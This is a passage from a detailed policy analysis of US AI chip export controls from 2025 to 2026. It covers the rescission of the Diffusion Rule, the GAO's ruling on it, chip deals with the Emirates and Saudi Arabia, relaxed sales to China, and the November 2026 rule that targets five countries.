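But the controls in force during that period applied mostly to China itself, so they are little evidence of what a cap on Portugal would have added. Anthropic also predicted that by 2027, countries limited to older chips could face training costs ten times higher. That prediction would not have applied to the middle tier, because the cap limited only total computing power and buyers there could have chosen the newest chips.

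The Carnegie Endowment's argument for covering the whole world is more persuasive. BIS added the Gulf and Central Asia to its controls in 2023, and smuggling then appeared in Southeast Asia. If BIS added Malaysia and Thailand, the smugglers might try India or Latin America. This risk is a reason to require licences, or at least reporting, everywhere, but it is not a reason for BIS to refuse an honest buyer more than 50,000 chips.

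The case for refusing that buyer depended on how soon one expected very powerful AI. Anthropic thought it could be 18 to 36 months away and would give the first country to build it a decisive advantage. If so, delaying other countries by two years would matter a great deal, even if they all caught up afterwards. A temporary lead mattered much less to a company worried about losing customers for a decade. Neither side estimated how many months of delay the caps would have caused.

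Anthropic, Microsoft and Carnegie agreed on more than their language suggests. All three supported security conditions for data centres, and Anthropic and Carnegie both wanted countries to be able to move up a tier. The administration could have kept the conditions and dropped the caps. It could also have required location checks, which the *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Framework* by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, recommended to make enforcement stronger and simpler. BIS instead chose to stop enforcing the whole rule and work out a replacement later.

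### The announcement of 13 May 2025

The decision to rescind the rule leaked before BIS announced it. On 7 May, Senator Pete Ricketts said in *Ricketts Statement on Trump Administration’s Plan to Rescind Biden AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) that he was pleased to hear of the plan. BIS confirmed it six days later, two days before exporters would have had to comply.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), which is less than a page long, says the requirements would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with regulation, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to "second-tier status". Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, called the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and told enforcement officials not to apply it. The main argument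 for the rule had been that it would stop shell companies in third countries from buying chips for China. BIS did not say what would now stop them.

It did publish three guidance documents that day, and these dealt with parts of the problem. The law firm Steptoe describes their contents:

- **Chinese chips.** General Prohibition 10 in the export regulations forbids anyone to use, sell, store or service an item if they know that someone has broken, or is about to break, US export rules in connection with it. BIS warned that certain Chinese AI chips, including Huawei's Ascend models, had probably been made in breach of those rules. Any company in the world that used one could therefore face US penalties.
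- **Training Chinese models.** Sellers and cloud providers might need a licence if they knew that someone would use their chips to train AI models for a Chinese company, where the models could serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. "Knowing" included being aware of a high probability. BIS could put a foreign company on the Entity List for such work even if it had broken no rule.
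- **Diversion.** BIS listed eleven warning signs that a customer might be diverting chips, and suggested checks for sellers to make on new customers and data centres.

The administration removed the caps that critics said would drive buyers to Huawei, and on the same day, in the first document, it warned those buyers that using Huawei's chips could break American law. A Malaysian data centre no longer faced a cap on Nvidia chips, but it had less freedom to choose Chinese ones.

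The other two documents made sellers and cloud providers responsible for noticing suspicious customers. Under the Diffusion Rule, a middle-tier buyer would have had to identify itself to BIS before buying many chips. Without the rule, BIS would often learn of a sale only if the seller became suspicious or someone reported it afterwards. Steptoe nevertheless saw no general retreat from chip controls, because the restrictions that predated the rule remained and BIS seemed ready to interpret them broadly.

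BIS gave no date for a replacement and did not say what it would contain, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs*. The administration announced chip deals with Gulf governments the same month.

### Unenforced but still law

In a PDF of its press release dated 12 May, BIS said that the Commerce Department had "initiated" a rescission of the rule, while on its web page of 13 May it said that the department had "announced" one. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) reports that BIS published an updated press release within three days, which may explain the difference. Neither version repealed the rule, because BIS had to publish another regulation to do that, and a year later it still had not done so.

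For more than a year, the Code of Federal Regulations required a licence for an H100 bound for Brazil, while BIS officials had orders not to enforce it. An exporter who relied on those orders took a small legal risk. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the government has five years to bring a case under the Export Control Reform Act. The government could in principle have penalised an unlicensed sale of June 2025 until June 2030, well into the next presidential term. General Prohibition 10 might also have created legal risk for anyone who later serviced the chips. The exporter could reply that BIS had announced it would not enforce the rule, but no court had ruled on that defence.

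Rumours that the Diffusion Rule would return added to the uncertainty. The Commerce Department denied them but confirmed that it was working on new export rules, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*.

### The dispute over the press release

On 19 November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether BIS had been allowed to do this by press release. Her question concerned the Congressional Review Act of 1996, which requires an agency to send each new rule to both houses of Congress and to the head of the GAO before the rule can take effect. Congress then has 60 days in which it can use special procedures to reject the rule. BIS had not sent anything to Congress or the GAO.

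The Commerce Department replied on 30 January 2026 that there was no rule to send. It said the press release only announced the start of a process that would end with a new regulation. It relied on *Soundboard Association v. FTC*, a 2018 court decision, under which an agency's action is final only if the agency has finished making its decision and the decision has legal consequences. The department added that it had merely told the public how it would use its enforcement discretion, and that the GAO had let other agencies do the same.

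GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (B-337935, published 12 May 2026) accepts part of the department's argument. BIS had only planned the repeal and had taken none of the steps needed to complete it, so Congress had nothing to review yet.

The order not to enforce, by contrast, took effect at once, applied to every exporter, and was not part of any consultation or draft that BIS might revise. The GAO therefore treated it as a final decision and a rule in its own right. The GAO also rejected the *Soundboard* test, which courts use to decide when a private party may sue an agency, because Congress's right to review a rule does not depend on whether anyone can sue over it.

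The harder issue was an exception in the act for rules about an agency's own procedures, provided they do not substantially affect outsiders. The GAO compared the press release with earlier announcements:

| Announcement | Year of GAO decision | Did Congress have to receive it? | GAO's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department would prosecute everyone who entered the country illegally | 2018 | No | Illegal entry was already a crime, and only the priorities of prosecutors changed |
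| Education Department gave student borrowers a 12-month grace period | 2024 | No | Borrowers still owed the payments, and penalties would resume |
| Credit union regulator stopped requiring reports on overdraft fees | 2026 | Yes | Credit unions no longer had a duty to report |
| BIS would not enforce the Diffusion Rule | 2026 | Yes | Duties to get licences and file reports no longer operated in practice |

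The department could fairly object that the Diffusion Rule, like the immigration law, had not been repealed. But the Justice Department had decided to enforce a law more often, and borrowers knew that their grace period would end. BIS had stopped enforcing a whole regulation against anyone, with no date for resuming. It had also weakened its own case by telling the GAO that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", since an announcement with that effect is hard to describe as internal procedure.

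The decision changed little for exporters. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) observe in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that the GAO cannot make BIS enforce a regulation. Congress could have voted to reject the non-enforcement policy, but the resolution would have needed President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto. Pillsbury reported after the decision that BIS had still not sent the press release to Congress or said whether it would.

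### Chinese companies' subsidiaries

The decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule also raised doubts about an older control that nobody in the administration had proposed to drop. Since November 2023, sellers had needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere in the world. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains how the Diffusion Rule made that requirement uncertain.

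The 2023 requirement for Chinese subsidiaries buying the most powerful chips was in section 744.23 of the regulations, which restricts sales to particular kinds of buyer. When BIS introduced its worldwide licence requirement in January 2025, it no longer needed a separate provision for these subsidiaries, so it moved the requirement into section 742.6, which applied to every destination. Four months later, BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, including the worldwide requirement in section 742.6. The old wording was no longer in section 744.23, and sellers could not be sure that the new wording still applied.

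BIS had left the requirement for somewhat weaker chips in section 744.23, with an odd result for sales in a country like Malaysia:

| Buyer in Malaysia | End of 2024 | Diffusion Rule as written | After 13 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian company buying many H100s | No licence | Licence, and a national cap | No licence in practice |
| Chinese company's subsidiary buying H100s | Licence | Licence | Unclear until 31 May 2026, then licence |
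| Chinese company's subsidiary buying weaker controlled chips | Licence | Licence | Licence |

For over a year, the rules on selling the stronger chips to a Chinese subsidiary were less certain than those on selling it the weaker ones.

BIS settled the matter on 31 May 2026, less than three weeks after the GAO decision, with guidance that the licence requirement had applied throughout. The non-enforcement policy covered these chips only if neither the buyer's headquarters nor its ultimate parent company was in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. This is the sensible reading, because the requirement was older than the Diffusion Rule and BIS had never said it would drop the requirement. But the May 2025 press release contained no such exception. It told officials not to enforce the rule, and companies had to work out which parts of the regulations this covered.

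BIS seems to have recognised that some had guessed wrong. It said that "bona fide operators" of data centres, a term it did not define, could keep using and servicing their chips "until further notice". Baker McKenzie thinks this concession covers operators that had acquired chips contrary to the guidance. BIS also left open whether a joint venture can have more than one ultimate parent, which would determine whether a data centre owned equally by a Malaysian and a Chinese company needs a licence.

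### How quickly a supplier can drop a duty

BIS abandoned the rule 118 days after publishing it, through a press release and an instruction from one under secretary to his staff. It did not need a vote in Congress or any other country's agreement, and it acted before the comment period closed. If BIS had first submitted the policy to Congress, as the GAO said it should have, exporters might have faced a few weeks' delay.

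The governments and companies that had objected to the rule welcomed its withdrawal. But its few promises to recipients lapsed with it, including the published ceilings for national validated users through 2027 and the fixed list of conditions for universal validated users. An Emirati company that had begun securing a data centre to qualify for 320,000 H100s had no claim against the United States. Nor would a neighbouring state have had one if it had come to rely on those security conditions for its safety.

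While the text remained in force, BIS could also have revived the duty as quickly as it dropped it, needing only to instruct officials to begin enforcing it. Another government would have had to follow BIS's press releases and guidance, which BIS could change at any time, to learn what the United States required of its companies, because the regulations still contained a duty that BIS was not enforcing.

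## Deals with single countries and companies, May 2025 to October 2026

On 15 May 2025, two days after BIS told its officials not to enforce the Diffusion Rule, President Trump attended the unveiling in Abu Dhabi of plans for the largest AI campus outside the United States. The United Arab Emirates still needed American permission for the chips, because BIS had stopped enforcing the worldwide licence requirement but not the older one from October 2023, which covered the Gulf. Emirati and Saudi companies therefore still needed a licence to buy H100s, which a Polish company could again buy without one.

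Over the next year and a half, the administration relaxed the older requirement for particular buyers rather than writing new tiers. It usually did so after the buyers' governments had offered something in return.

### What the Emirates promised

The two governments called their arrangement the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' official account, *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025), is only four paragraphs long. The United States would "facilitate" closer cooperation, including a 1-gigawatt data centre as the first part of a 5-gigawatt campus that met American security standards. The two governments would make it easier for Emirati funds to invest in the United States and set up a working group within 30 days to monitor progress.

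American officials said that G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, would build the campus and that American companies would operate the data centres. According to the Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the computing power was for "US hyperscalers" (the largest cloud companies) and "approved cloud service providers". The two governments would also work together to check who the customers were.

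The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the visit lists two further commitments. The Emirates would further align their national security regulations with those of the United States, including strong protections against diversion. They would also invest in, build or finance American data centres "at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE". If the campus reaches 5 gigawatts, the Emirates will have to support at least 5 gigawatts in the United States. This commitment is in addition to a plan to invest $1.4 trillion there over ten years.

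The matching commitment addressed a worry Anthropic had raised when defending the Diffusion Rule, that foreign subsidies would draw data centres away from America. The rule would have limited construction abroad, while the commitment let the Emirates build as much as it liked if it paid for an equal amount in the United States, which few other governments could afford.

None of these texts gives the number of chips the Emirates would receive. MEED's *US and UAE agree 5GW artificial intelligence campus* notes that the official statements did not name a chip either, although Reuters and others had reported a pending deal for up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year.

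### The first licences

The first approval that the Commerce Department announced for G42 came six months later and was much smaller. On 19 November 2025 the department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each. Using the conversion behind the Diffusion Rule's country cap, where 13,192 GB300s made up 790 million TPP, each approval comes to:

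35,000 × 59,900 TPP ÷ 15,824 TPP per H100 ≈ 132,000 H100s

That is only 7% of the 500,000 chips a year in the earlier reports. But it is more than two and a half times what the Diffusion Rule would have let a middle-tier country license over three years, so it exceeds even the doubled cap a country could have gotten by giving assurances. It also exceeds the 100,000 H100s that the rule would have let a validated national user hold at the end of 2025.

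The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* says both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". It does not list the requirements, and it says BIS "is engaging with the companies" about them, which suggests that some details were still open. In January 2026, Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, urged the government to write the standards into regulation to give emerging markets a reason to choose American technology over Chinese (Soliman 2026, in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*).

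The Saudi approval was part of a larger exchange. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the crown prince's visit that week describes an AI memorandum giving the kingdom access to American systems "while protecting U.S. technology from foreign influence". The fact sheet does not specify what the kingdom had to do to protect that technology. The State Department's description, reproduced in MLex's *US signs strategic partnership on AI with Saudi Arabia* (2025), includes the supply of advanced semiconductors but gives no quantity.

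During the same visit, Saudi Arabia raised its pledge of investment in the United States from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion and agreed to buy nearly 300 American tanks. The two countries also signed a defence agreement and completed negotiations on civil nuclear cooperation. Outsiders cannot tell which of these concessions, if any, Saudi Arabia made in exchange for the chips.

### A list of approved buyers

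In July 2026 BIS went further for the Emirates by writing the country's favorable treatment into the export regulations. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), which took effect on 10 July, moved the country out of two groups that BIS associates with weapons proliferation and into A:5, the list of closer partners that includes Germany and Belgium.

Ordinarily this would have ended the licence requirement for AI chips, because BIS exempts A:5 countries from it. BIS wrote an exception that kept the requirement for the Emirates alone, and then listed the buyers who no longer needed a licence:

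| Buyer in the Emirates | Treatment from 10 July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No licence |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | No licence, but the approval expires on 6 April 2027 |
| MGX, an Emirati investment company | Licence, with a favourable review |
| Other companies, including state-owned ones | Licence, unless BIS adds them to the list |

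BIS set no limit on how many chips the listed buyers could receive. Other companies could ask to join the list, and the Commerce Secretary had to consult the Secretary of State and the national security adviser and decide within 30 days. BIS would consider American security and foreign policy interests and the company's record of complying with export rules, but it published nothing comparable to the 19 paragraphs of conditions for validated end users. BIS's older restrictions on military and other forbidden uses still applied.

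In return for chips, the United States asked G42, the Emirates' leading AI company, and Core42 to become "U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, a condition the Diffusion Rule set for no one. If they missed the deadline, they would have to apply again to stay on the list. BIS did not define "U.S. companies", so it is unclear whether a new headquarters would be enough or whether Americans would have to own them.

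The Italian newspaper Il Foglio reported that critics fear G42's computing power could still be rented to China (Mattone, 2026, *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*). Making G42 American would put it more firmly under US law but would not by itself reveal who its customers are.

BIS justified the rule partly by the Emirates' export controls and cooperation with an American export control officer stationed there. It gave at least as much weight to military ties, trade and investment, and cited the country's "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, an American operation against Iran. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* treats the chips as a reward for that help. Other governments could hardly copy the Emirates' role in the war, even if they copied its customs procedures.

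### What has arrived

In May 2025, the Emirati ambassador to Washington said the campus would have 200 megawatts in 2026 (Al Otaiba (2025), *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*). Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reported that by December 2026, builders had finished two buildings for those 200 megawatts and G42's data-centre subsidiary was starting to commission them. The two buildings account for 4% of the planned 5 gigawatts and may not have had chips running yet.

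Saudi Arabia had some systems in use by then. In August 2026 AMD, an American rival to Nvidia, announced that its MI355X chips were serving Humain's customers (TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026)). In October Humain announced plans for up to 84 megawatts of Nvidia equipment, which it estimated at 27,000 chips. It planned to start installing the first chips in the last quarter of 2026 and newer ones in 2027 (EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026)).

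Humain's figures give a rough idea of how many chips the finished Emirati buildings could hold:

84,000 kW ÷ 27,000 chips ≈ 3.1 kW per chip

200,000 kW ÷ 3.1 kW ≈ 64,000 chips

This is nearly twice the number the Commerce Department authorised for G42 in November 2025, so G42 would need the July rule or further licences to fill the buildings itself.

Much of the capacity will serve American companies. Of Humain's 84 megawatts, 50 are for a US customer it did not name (The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026)). Both Gulf states will have large data centres on their territory, but this does not determine how much of the computing power their own researchers and companies can use.

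War has also changed the plans for the UAE campus. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the Emirates is replacing the single campus with smaller, hardened sites after Iran named the campus as a target.

### Two schemes open to more countries

The American AI Exports Program and the Pax Silica declaration were broader than the Gulf deals, but neither gave any country a right to chips.

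President Trump created the exports programme through Executive Order 14320 in July 2025. Groups of companies, rather than governments, propose packages for particular countries. Each package combines chips, data-centre equipment, AI models, security measures and applications. If the Commerce Department selects a package, the companies get priority for federal support such as loans, guarantees and diplomatic help. The order requires them to comply with export controls, including any licence needed for the chips. A buyer takes on the duties in its contract, but its government does not have to sign anything.

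Pax Silica is a declaration by governments about the supply chain for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. The United States launched it in December 2025 with Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Qatar and the Emirates signed in January 2026, and India in February. Members say they will cooperate on investment, reduce their dependence on unreliable suppliers and protect sensitive technology from countries of concern. These are political commitments, with no chip quotas and no penalties for members that ignore them.

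Several of these countries, including India, Israel and Singapore, had been in the Diffusion Rule's middle tier. Signing Pax Silica may have improved their standing in Washington, but the Emirates' experience suggests it did not directly increase their access to chips. Emirati companies still needed licences for six months after their government signed. When BIS relaxed the requirement in July, it cited the bilateral framework of May 2025 and did not mention Pax Silica.

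### Sales to China

The administration also relaxed the controls on China. On 15 January 2026, BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some advanced AI chips (Federal Register, 2026).

The new policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100 but has more and faster memory. Nvidia's GB300 is above the limit, at about 59,900 TPP. China could apply for chips somewhat better than the H100, while the Gulf companies could buy the GB300, which has almost four times the H100's TPP.

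An exporter that wants case-by-case review has to certify several things:

- **Supply.** The sale will not delay any American customer's order or use factory capacity needed for chips for American users.
- **Volume.** Total exports of the chip to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of what US customers have received, measured in TPP.
- **Customers.** The buyer has procedures to keep out military and blacklisted users, including those who would rent the chips remotely. The exporter must list intended remote users from China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela.
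- **Models.** A cloud provider using the chips will not pass on the weights of models trained on them to users it has not disclosed, unless BIS agrees.
- **Testing.** An independent American laboratory will check samples from every shipment, in the United States, to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter stated.

The volume limit depends on American purchases. If US customers had received one million H200s, up to 500,000 could go to China, about ten times the number of H100s in the Diffusion Rule's cap for an ordinary middle-tier country. BIS could still refuse any of these sales. The limit applies separately to each model of chip, so it does not cap China's total computing power.

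BIS kept the presumption of denial for everything else, which led to some odd results. A Chinese company could get case-by-case review for H200s in Shanghai, but its subsidiary in Malaysia faced a presumption of denial for the same chips. A university in Zimbabwe or Haiti did too, because China and Macau were the only arms-embargoed destinations for which BIS changed the policy. The easier review also applied only to exports from the United States, so a shipment straight from Taiwan to China still faced a presumption of denial.

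The United States had approved sales of Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies by November 2026, according to a Financial Times report cited by Arab News (*US approved sale of Nvidia, AMD chips to Chinese companies, FT reports*, 2026).

The table compares these terms with those that BIS wrote for friendly countries, first in the Diffusion Rule and then in the Emirates rule:

| | Middle-tier company with national validated status (January 2025) | Buyer in China (January 2026) | G42 (July 2026) |
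|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | One approval per country | Licence, case by case | No licence until April 2027 |
| Power of each chip | No limit | TPP below 21,000, and a limit on memory bandwidth | No limit |
| Quantity | 100,000 H100s at the end of 2025, 320,000 in 2027 | Half of US purchases of the same chip | No limit |
| Site security | FedRAMP High, with a yearly certificate | A description for BIS | No published standard |
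| Customers | List sent to BIS twice a year | Description of checks, and a list of remote users from eight places | No published reporting duty |
| Testing of chips | None | American laboratory | None |

The middle-tier company would have had by far the most detailed security duties. An Indian operator would have needed a roving guard or a 15-minute alarm response, while an exporter selling to a Chinese buyer only has to describe the site's physical security. BIS expected a validated operator to hold very large numbers of the newest chips, so it wanted to protect the site. For China, it relied mainly on limiting chip quality and giving American customers priority.

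That explains the difference but doesn't fully justify it. In January 2025, BIS had argued that advanced chips needed strict protection because they might reach China. A year later, it was prepared to approve sales to China of chips as fast as the H100. A government that had spent money to meet the 2025 standard could reasonably have asked why that standard still mattered.

### The draft that BIS withdrew

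BIS tried to write a general replacement for the Diffusion Rule. On 26 February 2026 it sent a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House office that reviews regulations. Its stated purpose was to rescind parts of the Diffusion Rule and create a "more streamlined framework" for the secure use of American AI technology abroad, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026). The government's regulatory agenda refers to rescinding "portions" of the Diffusion Rule, which suggests that BIS meant to keep some of it.

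BIS withdrew the draft on 13 March, 15 days after submitting it. Chemical Facility Security News found no explanation and expected BIS to submit a revised version soon (*BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). Tom's Hardware reports that the Commerce Department had been considering tiered licensing for advanced chips, and attributes the reversal to opposition from the American AI industry (*New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers*).

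The episode suggests that the administration had not rejected tiers on principle. It had condemned the Diffusion Rule for putting countries in a second tier, yet ten months later it was considering general licensing in tiers. Foreign governments had even less chance to respond than in January 2025, when BIS published the rule and invited comments. The next general rule, in November 2026, mainly covered remote access to chips.

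### The licence letter on Anthropic's models

In June 2026, Anthropic switched off its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, because of a letter from the Commerce Department. The letter required a licence to provide them to any foreign person, including foreign nationals living in the United States, so Anthropic could not comply just by blocking connections from abroad.

Woodward and Rogoyski write that the models' ability to break into computer systems reportedly prompted the letter. According to Anthropic, a preview version had found serious security flaws in all the main operating systems and browsers without human help.

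The Diffusion Rule's control on model weights had restricted users less. It limited who could receive a copy of a model but let people abroad use it over the internet, and it made exceptions for companies from the 18 first-tier partners. The 2026 letter did not distinguish between allies and other countries. A British company lost access just as an Indian one did, and neither had a contractual remedy.

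The Commerce Department soon relaxed the restriction, starting with chosen recipients, as with the Gulf chips. According to a legal update by the law firm Mayer Brown, which Woodward and Rogoyski cite, the department authorised release to specific trusted partners in June. It partly lifted the licence requirement on 1 July.

Woodward and Rogoyski, researchers at the University of Surrey in England, responded by asking what a dependent country could do. They think most such countries cannot afford to train their own frontier models, since two countries control about 90% of the computing power for these systems. They recommend negotiating guarantees of access, running models on domestic hardware, sharing computing power within a region and keeping open-weight models as a reserve.

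In July 2026, the best fallback for an ally that lost access to American models was a Chinese one, Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K3. British and American government testers compared it with leading closed models on 41 recent software vulnerabilities. Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, the most serious kind of break-in, while the best closed models did so on about 20 of the 41. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. It was therefore a usable but weaker substitute, and it came from the country that American controls were mainly meant to hold back.

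Whether such a restriction makes the world safer depends on who can get round it. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models this as a race between sophisticated attackers and the many people who defend computer systems. Each group finds a substitute for a withheld model at some constant rate λ, so its chance of having one after t years is:

1 − e^(−λt)

Commey assumes, for illustration, rates of 0.95 for attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which would give 61% of attackers and 50% of defenders a substitute after one year. Withholding the model would then leave a larger share of defenders than of attackers without one. Commey warns that release could still do more harm than good, for example by helping casual criminals who have no substitute. But a nationality rule does risk depriving defenders more than attackers, because a foreign intelligence service may steal a model or buy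 access through an intermediary, while a hospital in an allied country will probably go without.

### Negotiated deals compared with published tiers

The Diffusion Rule was more transparent for companies than the deals that followed. An operator in Brazil or Poland could read the security conditions, work out its maximum number of chips for each quarter and start preparing before it spoke to any official. The Commerce Department's announcement did not include the terms that G42 and Humain accepted in November 2025, so a company in another country could not use them as a model. The difference is smaller for governments, because BIS never published its test for the first tier or the wording of the assurances that would double a country's cap. Some secrecy in a deal may also be useful, because a detailed public account of a data centre's defences would help attackers.

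Tiers also treated countries more equally than the deals did, at least within each tier. Giving Malta and India the same cap was not always fair, but Malta did not have to offer anything for its share. Under the deals, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates received the same number of chips in November 2025, but eight months later BIS gave licence-free access to Emirati government agencies and did not change Saudi Arabia's status. Supporters of case-by-case deals can answer that countries differ in how well they prevent diversion and that a common cap ignores this. BIS did credit the Emirates with improving its controls, but it also cited investment and help against Iran, which have little to do with preventing diversion.

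Negotiation clearly served the Emirates better than the tiers would have. The country had money, energy and a useful military position, and it obtained more chips than the published schedule allowed, as well as an American promise to ease its investments. A country with none of these advantages would have preferred the schedule. The United States also did well, because it could ask for things that a security regulation could not reasonably require, such as matching data centres in America. This is a drawback for an AI treaty, because if a rich state can pay for access partly with investment, the exporter has a reason to ask for less on safety or security.

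Durability is harder to compare. BIS abandoned the published tiers after 118 days, while the Emirati partnership was still growing after 14 months. Deals may last longer because both sides invest in them. Amazon, Microsoft and other American companies approved to operate in the Emirates now have their own reasons to oppose a reversal. But the partnership depends on decisions that only Washington can make. BIS wrote the list of approved buyers into its own regulations, which it can amend without asking the Emirates or inviting public comment. The Emirati plans also rely heavily on Nvidia, whose troubles in November 2026 raised doubts about them (Hancock (2026), in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*).

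The approval for G42 and Core42 lasts less than nine months. Unless they become American companies or BIS approves them again, they will need licences for new chips from April 2027, when much of the campus will still be under construction.

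## The November 2026 rule and its list of five countries

On 19 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, eighteen months after telling its officials not to enforce it. The repeal is the last part of a longer regulation, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, which also created two new licence requirements. One applies to advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The other applies to chips in overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries, or from Macau.

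The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule, but the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, according to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A foreign government that wants different terms may therefore have to persuade officials outside BIS. Executive Order 14434 replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (SI) in US government documents, so an "advanced SI semiconductor" is what earlier rules called an advanced AI chip.

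Like the Diffusion Rule, this was an interim final rule, with comments due by 19 January 2027. Exporters had four months to prepare in January 2025, but the new licence requirements applied three days after BIS released the text. Morrison Foerster does mention a conditional 30-day grace period for goods already on their way.

### What BIS repealed and what it kept

The repeal removed the worldwide licence requirement and its national caps. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investor newsletter, describes the deleted sections, including the licence exceptions for first-tier buyers and small orders, and the list where BIS would have named governments that gave it assurances. BIS also removed the control on model weights and the foreign direct product rule that extended that control to models trained abroad.

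Gayed's list includes the validated end user programme for data centres. BIS opened that programme in October 2024, before the Diffusion Rule, so on this reading the repeal undid more than BIS's January 2025 changes. A Malaysian or Kazakh operator willing to meet 19 paragraphs of security conditions would no longer have a published way to be approved in advance.

Removing the control on model weights does not guarantee foreigners access to American models. Five months earlier, the Commerce Department had used a letter to one company, Anthropic, to restrict access more tightly than the published control would have.

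Morrison Foerster identifies two important parts of the Diffusion Rule that BIS kept. One is the licence exception for companies that develop, manufacture or store chips, so a Malaysian server plant should still not need licences for the chips that pass through it. The other is the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing. BIS could hardly have dropped that reach, because its new control on data centres applies in every country and most data-centre chips come from Taiwan.

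The Diffusion Rule had replaced the 2023 licence requirement for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 with the worldwide one. If BIS had only deleted the worldwide requirement, neither requirement would have covered countries such as Saudi Arabia and Vietnam, so BIS restored the 2023 requirement and added the five countries to it.

### Why these five countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it chose the five countries because of the risk of diversion, but it described that risk in two ways. The rule's summary calls it "higher-than-normal", while the background section calls it "unacceptable". These are different standards, because a country's risk can be above average and still be acceptable. *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) points out that BIS did not present its evidence for each country.

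CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026) attributes the new restrictions to Chinese companies' use of data centres in Southeast Asia to get round the controls on shipments. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to that autumn's Nvidia scandal, which centred on Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. US officials say Megaspeed may have helped move Nvidia chips to China, while the company says its business was lawful, according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

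On 23 November, four days after the rule took effect, BIS announced that it was adding Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. Sellers now need a licence to supply them with anything under US export jurisdiction, and BIS will refuse applications by default. According to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), BIS listed three of the seven under Malaysia, three under Singapore and one under Thailand. BIS cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion, but did not say that any diversion had taken place.

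Even as evidence of risk, these listings cover only three of the five countries. BIS listed none of the companies under Indonesia or Brazil.

Brazil's inclusion is the hardest to explain. The country is far from the other four, and The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) criticises BIS for never giving a reason for including it. According to the article, the most likely reason is a project under construction at the port of Pecém, in the north-east, which it links to TikTok and its Chinese parent, ByteDance. If so, BIS imposed a licence requirement on buyers throughout Brazil because of one site. BIS did not need that requirement to control ByteDance's own purchases, because a company with a Chinese parent already needed a licence to buy these chips anywhere in the world.

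In January 2025, Lithuanian ministers also had to guess why their country was outside the first tier. Brazil at least knows that the problem is diversion, but not which cases BIS had in mind or what would persuade BIS to remove it from the list. According to BIS's summary of the rule, the Secretary of Commerce can add a country after consulting either the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, but the summary gives no procedure for removing one.

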